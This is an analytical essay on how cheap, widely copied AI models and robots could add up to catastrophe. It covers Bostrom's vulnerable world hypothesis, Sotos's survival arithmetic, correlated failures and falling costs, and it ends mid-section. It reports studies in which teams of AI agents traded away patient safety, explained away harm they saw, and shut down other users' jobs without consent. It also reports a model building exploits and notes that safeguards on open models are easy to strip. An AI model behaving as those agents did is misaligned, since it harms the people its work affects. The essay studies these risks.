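# Cheap AI and robotics as a route to catastrophe: many instances, open models and self-replication

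## The argument and where it came from

Cheap AI and robots could lead to catastrophe by letting very many people own systems that can do great harm. The chance of disaster may be negligible for any one owner but large for all the owners together. This argument is older than today's AI, and its best-known illustration is about nuclear weapons.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two panes of glass had been enough to make a nuclear bomb. He calls this thought experiment "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both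 of which are very hard to make.

Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret for long. Persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had then banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the expelled students and professors would have speculated about the reason. Some would have guessed right, and a few of those would have talked. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Confiscating the ingredients would have worked no better, because they are as common as glass, metal and batteries. Even in the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, nobody uses electricity or glass any more, and people who keep forbidden materials risk execution on the spot.

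In this story, civilization falls because hundreds of people each destroy a city with a bomb, without needing to coordinate. Bostrom expects hundreds because, in a large enough population, a small fraction of people will do almost anything, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or a wish to see what happens. John Sotos has turned similar reasoning into a mathematical model.

### The argument in five premises

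A *model* is the trained core of an AI system. Its *weights* are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that determine what the model does with an input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) distinguishes this from both fully open-source software and remote access. An *agent* is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a robot arm, that works through a task of many steps without a person approving each one. An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, or one machine, that can act separately from the others.

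AI instances may become very numerous. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a near-future model whose training hardware could later run millions of copies, each able to work on its own task. He has in mind copies in a data centre, where one operator can stop them all, but copies of a downloaded model run wherever people have put them and may have as many operators as there were downloads.

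The argument then goes as follows.

1. AI systems and machines able to cause great harm become cheap.
2. They spread to many actors, and nobody can recall them.
3. Among so many actors, some will misuse them or lose control of them.
4. One such failure, or a few, would be catastrophic.
5. No safeguard holds in every instance.

Therefore catastrophe becomes likely overall, even if any given instance or actor is very unlikely to cause it. This is the *many-instance problem*.

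All five premises have to hold of the same technology. Kitchen knives satisfy four of them: they are cheap, they are everywhere, some people stab others with them, and no safeguard prevents every stabbing. Civilization survives knives because they fail premise 4. Hydrogen bombs satisfy premise 4 but fail premise 1. The argument needs a technology that is both cheap enough and destructive enough, though it need not be as cheap as a knife or as destructive as a hydrogen bomb.

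Self-replication, in which a system makes working copies of itself that can also copy themselves, strengthens premise 2. Ordinarily, the number of instances depends on how many people download a file or buy a machine. If instances can copy themselves, the number can grow without any further human decision, and anyone trying to recall them has to remove copies faster than new ones appear.

Premises 2 and 5 already describe open-weight AI fairly well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" after a release, and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the developer has no way of knowing when somebody removes them. There is much less evidence so far for premise 4. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which describes open-weight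 models as having "no undo button", acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of them, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning seems only partly right, because years of use without a catastrophe are some evidence that models as capable as those already in use are safe, though they tell us very little about stronger ones.

### Joy and Rees

Much of the argument was in print by April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), by Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. The essay compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three emerging technologies: genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy argued that the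 newer technologies would require neither large facilities nor rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause accidents and abuses that had once been beyond their reach. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

The essay also contains an early form of premise 2. Joy pointed out that uranium has to be mined and refined, whereas anyone can copy ideas, and wrote that "once they are out, they are out." Governments had developed the old weapons, but companies seeking profit would develop the new technologies, and Joy thought this would make dangerous work much harder to separate from ordinary business.

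Self-replication alarmed Joy most, because a bomb goes off once but "one bot can become many". He treated copying inside computer networks as a nuisance that at worst takes down a machine or a network, and was more afraid of things that multiply in the physical world. That distinction was reasonable in 2000, but it is weaker for the kind of model Amodei describes, which has no body and can still operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

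Joy thought molecular "assemblers", machines that would build things atom by atom, were quite likely within twenty years, but they had not appeared by 2020. Much of the essay's alarm depends on those machines, particularly the "gray goo" scenario, in which runaway replicators consume the biosphere. The general argument applies to any technology that meets the five premises, but the failed prediction is a reason to ask for evidence about each technology separately. Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", the deliberate abandonment of some lines of research, modeled on the American decision to give up biological weapons.

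Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published the book *Our Final Century* three years later. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, an article announcing the book, Rees (2003) imagines "millions of independent fingers on the button of a doomsday machine". One person's irrational act or mistake could then kill everyone. Because a mistake would be enough, premise 3 does not depend only on the number of murderous people.

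Rees immediately doubts that the world could reach that point. The situation may be too unstable to arise, just as nobody can build a very high house of cards. Well before doomsday machines were common, millions of people would be able to cause events as bad as the worst terrorist attacks of the time, and the fear of unpreventable repetitions might corrode society until it slid backwards. Rees's forecast is therefore milder than the famous image. It also contains an objection to the five premises, because the spread of lesser destructive powers might wreck the economy that makes such powers cheap, or frighten governments into action, before the greater ones arrive.

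In a review titled *Our Final Century*, Campbell (2003) reports that Rees put the chance of our civilization surviving the century at no better than even. The subtitle of Rees's book, *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, overstated this by applying the odds to humanity as a whole. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, expected many readers to be sceptical of the book because so many earlier prophecies of the end had failed. Those failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions about dates, but they are less relevant to an argument about what happens when millions of people gain a power that only a few states have held, because that has not happened before.

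Rees made one forecast precise enough to check. He publicly bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. UnHerd reported that the deadline passed without a result because the outcome depended on whether Covid-19 had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Even a win for Rees would have been weak support for the many-instance argument, since the cause would have been an accident at a state virology institute rather than the actions of a lone amateur.

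### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019) pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Many people had voiced the idea before 2019, but Nielsen knows of no in-depth analysis earlier than Bostrom's (*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2023).

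The *semi-anarchic default condition* is roughly the world as it is, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it "virtually impossible" for individuals or small groups on their territory to carry out illegal acts, in particular acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
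- **Limited capacity for global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems and protecting global commons, particularly where the stakes are high and vital national security interests are involved.
- **Diverse motivations.** A large population of actors has a "wide and recognizably human distribution of motives". Many act substantially from self-interest, and some, the *apocalyptic residual*, would "act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves".

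Exiting the condition would take far stronger policing and global governance than exist today. Bostrom therefore sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at a level where people who dislike surveillance or world government might still accept them. He defines *civilizational devastation* as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting more than a decade. As a share of population, the death toll would be over twice that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by at most about 15 per cent, and the world economy recovered most of the loss within a few years.

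Easy nukes are an example of a *Type-1 vulnerability*, a technology "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the actions of the apocalyptic residual make civilizational devastation extremely likely. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a full year to build, terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom is inclined not to count this as a vulnerability of civilization. A pathogen that took the same people just as long to make would count if a single release could kill billions, because one success anywhere would be enough. This is why premise 4 is worded "one such failure, or a few". The number of failures needed depends heavily on the technology.

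Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, adding only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen explains that humanity's survival so far does not show that no easy recipe for ruin exists. Chance could have missed one because it searches an enormous space of possibilities very slowly, while a person who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous part. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be unknown there and would seem absurd until the planet's chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark.

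If that reply is right, people were safe in the past partly because few of them had the understanding, and AI that supplies expert understanding cheaply would weaken that protection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies this argument to biology. It cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number, and predicts that AI assistants will multiply the number. Strict proportion is a strong assumption, since the newcomers might be more or less dangerous than trained biologists, but it is hard to dispute that the risk would rise as more people gained the ability.

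### Other routes to catastrophe

Much of the discussion of AI risk is about a single leading system that escapes its developer's control or that its owner uses to seize power. Amodei lists both dangers separately from misuse for destruction. Careful work on the leading system addresses most of the risk in both cases. It does much less against the danger in the many-instance argument, where the harm could start from an altered copy of last year's model on hardware the developer doesn't know about.

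Bostrom classes the other danger, war between states, as a separate type, 2a, in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. A handful of nuclear powers would be no great worry if only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to. They become dangerous when fear of being struck first pushes ordinary leaders towards striking. With a Type-1 vulnerability, hardly anyone has a reason to cause devastation, and the danger comes from the large number of people who could. Climate change also involves many people, but each adds a little harm and a large share of them have to take part.

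*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) draws the boundaries differently, sorting scenarios in which AI leads to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intended to kill: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody. Its story about individuals is the closest to easy nukes. In it, small groups and their AI systems rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until they have worked out every point at which it could fail. But the many-instance problem equally includes an owner who carelessly loses control of an agent and intends no harm, because the problem is defined by the number of separate places where a failure can start.

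## The arithmetic of many instances

Suppose that one instance has a probability p of causing a disaster within a year. It then gets through the year without one with probability 1 − p. If N instances run side by side and nothing that happens to one affects the others, the probability that all of them get through is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one disaster is the remainder:

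1 − (1 − p)^N

If each instance has a one-in-a-million chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, a thousand instances give a 0.1 per cent chance of at least one disaster, a million give 63 per cent, and ten million make one almost certain. When p is small, this chance depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of disasters among N instances. While pN is well below 1, the chance is close to pN, so doubling the number of instances roughly doubles the risk. Once pN reaches 3, the chance is already 95 per cent, and extra instances mainly add disasters to a year that would probably have had one anyway.

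If a developer reports that a model fails catastrophically only once in a million instance-years, we therefore know little about the overall risk unless we also know N, the number of instances. We can also solve the same formula for the reliability that a safeguard would need at a given N.

### Sotos's model

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), Sotos applies this reasoning to the survival of a whole civilization. The model has two parameters. E is the number of people able to end civilization, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. P can cover more than malice, since accidents count too, and so do well-meaning people who misjudge a risk that others would have declined (philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse). The probability that civilization is still standing after y years is

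C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The exponent Ey measures *actor-years*, where one actor-year is one actor holding the dangerous capability for one year. In this model, a thousand actors holding it for one year pose the same risk as one actor holding it for a thousand years.

Setting C(y) to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(EP), where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded. Average survival is longer than the median because a few civilizations last a very long time, but it is always slightly less than 1/(EP). Sotos uses 1/(EP) as an upper limit on L, the civilization lifetime in the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many detectable civilizations the galaxy holds.

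Sotos used PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, to estimate E at roughly 180,000 capable authors. If P is one in ten million, median survival is about 39 years, and the chance that civilization ends in any given year is 1.8 per cent. If P is one in a hundred million, median survival is about 390 years and the annual risk is 0.18 per cent.

Authorship is weak evidence of capability. A genetics paper may list a statistician, or a department head who has not worked at a bench for years, while many technicians and company scientists never publish. Authors who share a name are also hard to tell apart in an index. More seriously, nobody has shown that any of these 180,000 people could end civilization today. The count measures the size of a profession, and it becomes a value for E only if the profession's tools become powerful enough to do so. By then, capable AI might have given the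 same power to people who have never written a paper.

There is even less evidence for the value of P. If 180,000 people had held this power for the past twenty years, civilization would have survived 3.6 million actor-years. The chance of that would be under 3 per cent if P were one in a million, but 70 per cent if P were one in ten million. That record could not distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion, and the forecast for the next century depends on which is correct.

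In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a newer estimate based on what people could do in a laboratory, Righetti (2025) puts the number able to engineer a virus at about 89,000, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000. Sotos's figure falls inside that range, but Righetti models a much milder outcome, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. The central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, about one five-hundredth of what Bostrom requires for civilizational devastation. Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year without AI help, and Sotos's more hopeful value of P gives a slightly higher annual chance that civilization ends. If Righetti is even roughly right, the 390-year case greatly overstates the present danger from lone attackers.

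This calculation may understate the future danger because E need not stay at 180,000. If P is one in a hundred million, the median survival time is about 390 years when E is constant, but only 29 years when E doubles every five years. Most of the risk comes near the end of those 29 years, when several million people have the capability. The growth rate of E can therefore matter more than its present value, and instances that can copy themselves could make E grow even faster.

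### Unequal actors and uncertain rates

Sotos's formula gives every actor the same P, but in practice a few people probably account for most of the danger. For a fixed group of actors with a given average P, unequal values of P lower the group's chance of survival. The probability that no actor causes a disaster is the product of their individual values of 1 − P, and by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, a product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when the numbers are all equal.

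Using the average probability for every actor usually makes little difference to the result. If a thousand actors each have a 0.001 probability of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of a year without one is 37 per cent. If ten of them have a probability of 0.1 and the other 990 are harmless, the average is the same and the chance is 35 per cent. Only extreme cases make a large difference. If one actor is certain to cause a disaster and the other 999 are harmless, the average is still 0.001, but the chance of a year without disaster is zero.

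Inequality matters more when a capability spreads, because the newcomers may differ from the people who already had it. Righetti estimates that a biologist with a doctorate and laboratory training is about ten times as likely to attempt an attack in any year as a science or engineering graduate, and about thirty times as likely as a member of the wider population in the model. Righetti then considers an AI system that enables a further 10 per cent of those graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The number of capable people rises elevenfold, to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, to 1 per cent, even though Righetti also assumes that the help makes graduates and others twice as likely to try. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the estimates gave a similar median increase, from 0.1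 to 0.6 per cent. So risk grows with the number of capable people, but by less than the strict proportion that Hendrycks and colleagues assumed for engineered pandemics.

Uncertainty about P, the chance that one actor causes a catastrophe in a given year, raises the average chance of survival. Suppose all actors share the same P. If P is known to be 0.001, the chance of survival over 1,000 actor-years is 37 per cent. If P is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, its average is still 0.001, but the chance of survival is 57 per cent, the average of 100 per cent and 13.5 per cent. As P rises, survival falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the gain if P is 0 is bigger than the loss if P is 0.002. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

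When P is uncertain in this way, a safe record is evidence that it is lower. Someone who initially thought P was equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, and then saw 1,000 actor-years pass safely, should put the probability that P is 0 at 88 per cent. The inference applies only to the capability people had during those years, because a more powerful model would have a new P and no record.

Uncertainty about P can raise the risk well above what a best guess implies. Jensen's inequality does not rule this out, because it compares cases with the same *average* P, and people who estimate a rare risk usually give a best guess, which can be far below their average. With 180,000 actors and a best guess for P of one in a hundred million, the risk for the coming year is 0.18 per cent. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the true value is a hundred times higher, the risk rises to 1.8 per cent, and about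 nine tenths of that comes from the higher value.

The spread of rates matters just as much in the astronomical part of Sotos's argument. Sotos calculates that only one in 10^24 civilizations is left after 80 times the population's median survival time, because half are lost in each of the 80 periods. He offers this as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilizations. But the figure holds only if every civilization faces the same annual risk. If the risk instead varied between civilizations along an exponential distribution, with low values the most common, about one in 81 would remain after 80 times the population's median survival time, because the survivors would increasingly be those that had faced little danger from the start.

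If one civilization in 81 survives, self-destruction explains little of why we see no others. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that if only 99 per cent of civilizations annihilated themselves, this would do little to resolve the puzzle, and one in 81 is a slightly higher survival rate. The paper finds that properly accounting for scientific uncertainty leaves a substantial probability that humanity is alone, without assuming that other civilizations killed themselves. The lack of visible civilizations is therefore poor evidence that technological species usually suffer many-instance disasters.

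### Failures that come together

The formula for the chance of at least one disaster also requires the instances to fail independently. If 1,000 instances each have a 0.001 chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that either all fail or none does, the chance is 0.1 per cent. The expected number of failures is one in both cases.

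Whether independent or correlated failures are worse depends on how many failures civilization can absorb. If a single failure is fatal, independent failures are far worse, because there are 1,000 separate chances of disaster. If the world can cope with nine failures but not ten, correlated failures are worse. The probability that ten or more independent instances fail is only about one in nine million, while the probability that all 1,000 correlated instances fail together is one in a thousand.

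Real systems probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and much of both dangers remains when failures are partially correlated. If half of each instance's risk comes from a flaw that all of them share and half from independent causes, the chance of at least one failure is still 39 per cent. The chance that the shared flaw makes all 1,000 fail is 0.05 per cent, half of what it was under perfect correlation.

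Copies of one model have the same weights, so an input that makes one misbehave will probably make the others misbehave too, and a person who finds a way around one copy's safeguards can use it against every unmodified copy. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which every agent in a group of identical agents saw the same record of an earlier success. In all 24 of these runs, the whole group chose the same option. If a model picks an option 99 per cent of the time when it sees a certain input, nearly every copy that sees that input will pick it, even if the copies do not communicate.

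Using different models may be only a partial remedy, because it is unclear how much they differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a large literature assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that variety is beneficial. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses the "component sharing hypothesis", which holds that systems built on the same underlying model or the same training data tend to fail the same people. If so, thousands of customized versions of one downloaded model would still share many weaknesses.

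Models from rival companies may also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had since become known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the errors are similar because the models learned from much of the same internet text, companies refine them with similar human feedback, and they have similar architectures.

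These correlations are less striking than they look, because the study measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters with no skill could guess independently, scattering their forecasts around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. On questions where half the answers are yes, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.84. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on what researchers take independence to look like, and on which models and questions they include. The case for shared flaws is therefore strong for copies of a single model and much less settled for models from different companies. Even a reliable correlation between forecasting errors would not show that the same models become dangerous at the same time.

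Correlation also changes what N should be. A thousand copies that always fail together amount to one chance of failure. Someone who sets N to the number of running copies may therefore greatly overestimate the chance of at least one disaster and underestimate how large a disaster would be.

### When one release is not fatal

In Sotos's model, any single act can end civilization. Cooper (2013) argues in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that every species that enters its space age will soon use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. But the parameters that Sotos quotes from Cooper's model imply about 1,000 releases a year, none of which is enough to end civilization by itself, so the danger comes from the accumulated deaths.

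A simple example shows how the two kinds of model differ. Suppose that 1,000 releases occur every year and that each kills one in a thousand of the people then alive. After one year 37 per cent of the population remains, and after ten years hardly anyone does. But as the population shrinks, so does the number of people who might release something. If releases start at 1,000 a year and fall in proportion to the population, half the population is alive after one year and 9 per cent after ten. This slowdown makes complete extinction much harder to reach, but it does not prevent civilizational devastation in Bostrom's sense, since 15 per cent of the population would be dead in about two months in both cases.

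A thousand releases a year is also a very strong assumption. Righetti's baseline estimates imply less than one attack per century by a lone actor able to engineer a virus, a rate more than 100,000 times lower. The two figures do not contradict each other, because Cooper was writing about a future in which the means are far more widespread. But a world moving from the lower rate to the higher one would go through a long series of lesser attacks, and governments would have time to react, much as Rees suspected. Sotos's model has no such warning period, because it ends with the first event.

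### Instances that affect one another

Correlated instances can fail together without interacting. The formula also does not hold if instances behave differently when others are present, because p is then no longer a fixed property of each instance. Two recent studies found effects of this kind.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals on the data provided, so the finished program showed which one the agents had favoured.

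Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. A team of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two somewhat weaker models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its behaviour when working alone predicted how a team of its copies would behave. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, had already reported from 12 tasks that teams behave less ethically than single models.

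Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts, were less likely to test the whole program, and more often ignored or explained away harm they saw. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing harm and attempting a fix accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. The link was weaker for the recommender. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. The researchers tested only Claude models, and agents working for a single manager differ greatly from millions of copies with separate owners.

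Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, come closer to that situation by giving each user a separate agent. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where users competed for something scarce, such as clinic appointments or a shared computing budget. In every setting, separate agents did worse than a single coordinator serving everyone. When sharing the computing budget, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 per cent.

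Larger groups also became more passive. As the number of agents sharing the budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models shut down or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the interference and poor group results are separate problems.

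If p rises with N, risk grows faster than the number of instances. If ten times as many instances also made each one twice as likely to fail, the expected number of failures would rise twentyfold. However, neither study measured anything catastrophic, and interaction does not always make failure more likely. In the clinic setting, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. That remedy worked because the experimenters could instruct every agent, whereas nobody can instruct all the copies of a model that strangers have downloaded. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that shared workspaces outside the laboratory may lack a team leader or added guidance.

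## How a dangerous capability becomes cheap

Premise 1, that AI systems able to cause great harm become cheap, covers several costs. The developer who first reaches a capability pays for the research, the failed experiments and a very large training run. A later developer who reproduces it pays less, because methods and chips have improved and the first developer has shown it can be done. Someone who already has the model's weights pays only for the hardware and electricity to run them.

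The cost of first developing a dangerous capability largely determines when it appears and who has it initially. How many actors have it later depends on the cheapest way to get it, which is to run the model if its weights are available and to reproduce the model if they are not.

The cost of reproducing an AI capability can fall quickly. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

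If the cost of a training run falls by a constant factor r every year, it takes ln 1,000 / ln r years to fall a thousandfold. If the cost falls threefold a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000, which a small company could afford, in about 6.3 years. If it falls tenfold a year, this would take 3 years.

### What lowers the cost

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computation. Most of the gain has come from a few big changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Transformers process a whole passage in parallel, whereas LSTMs read it one word at a time.

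The gains from new methods also depend on the scale of training. A 2024 estimate put them at 22,000-fold over a decade, but for a training run of 10^16 operations the figure could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement expected from chips. This suggests that small developers benefit less from new methods than the headline rates imply. But a gaming card performs 10^16 operations within minutes, so the result is weak evidence of what $100,000 would buy.

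Chips improve more steadily. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years, and that hardware using less precise numbers can increase it by up to another factor of ten.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In figures collected by the research group Epoch AI, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used its much larger R1 model to train a version of the same size, which scored 62 per cent and cost no more per word to run. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from textbook material that GPT-3.5 had generated and matched or beat some models about twice their size.

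Distillation lets later developers acquire some of the capabilities that the first developer paid to develop. But they need a stronger model to copy from, and enough of its answers on the right subjects. A model that refuses questions about pathogens would pass on little of that knowledge directly, though its general reasoning skill might still carry over.

Compression makes a finished model cheaper to run. *Quantization* stores each weight in fewer bits, and *pruning* removes weights that contribute little. A model with 33 billion weights takes up 66 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, too much for a gaming graphics card. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 16.5 gigabytes and fits on a good one. Many newer models use only a fraction of their weights for each word, which saves computation but not storage.

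Ordinary software can supply much of what a small model lacks. A model with a search engine, a library of documents and a program that tests its work does not need to memorize every fact or be right the first time. Published information can also replace some of the skill a task requires. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users. Each fix showed where a flaw was, so the model did not have to find one.

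### How fast costs are falling

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They looked mainly at the models that performed best for their price. They attributed about a threefold fall in cost each year to better algorithms, and the rest of the decline to cheaper chips and competition between sellers. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. This difference matters because dangerous capabilities are more likely to need the strongest models.

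Tadepalli (2026) gives the newest estimate in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooling one estimate for running models with three for training them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *The Closing Window* (2026) give ranges for training alone.

| Source | What falls | Fall per year | Time to fall 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Computation for a fixed task | 2.5-fold (range 1.5 to 7.5) | 7.5 years (3.4 to 16) |
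| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Training computation | 2- to 6-fold | 4 to 10 years |
| *The Closing Window* | Training computation | 3- to 60-fold | 1.7 to 6.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a model at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 3 to 4.3 years |

Only the last row includes cheaper chips. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, Tadepalli's central rate becomes about 3.5-fold a year, and the $100 million run costs $100,000 after about five and a half years.

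The highest rates deserve some suspicion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. Treating that difference as a trend would imply a 240-million-fold improvement every year. Even the more careful estimates are based on short periods, and nobody knows whether the rates will last long enough for a thousandfold fall.

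### From the frontier to a home computer

Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch's data include a distilled model with 8 billion weights that scored 61 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in May 2025. Two years earlier GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion weights, had scored 31 per cent.

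Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than test scores suggest. It can hardly be much shorter than the lag for open-weight models of any size. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight models 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026.

Home hardware has run increasingly large models since then. In November 2026, Edge0 (2026) released a model with 145 billion weights that runs on a laptop with a peak memory use of 29 gigabytes. That is 1.6 bits per weight, so either the compression is extreme or the laptop holds only part of the model in memory at a time. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a project that runs a 1.5-terabyte model in 25 gigabytes of memory. The model runs slowly, and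 at most a sixtieth of it fits in memory at once.

Someone who can wait overnight for one answer loses little by using a slow model, but speed matters much more for an agent that has to take thousands of steps. A model running on a home computer may match last year's best model on a test, but the computer cannot run thousands of copies at once, as a data centre can.

### Who meets a danger first

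When training becomes more efficient, poorer developers can do what only rich ones could do before, and rich ones can do something new. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) named these the *access effect* and the *performance effect* in a discussion of training data. Pilz and colleagues apply both ideas to spending on computing.

In their model, performance is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Either improvement reduces the investment needed to reach a given performance (the access effect) and increases the performance a given investment buys (the performance effect).

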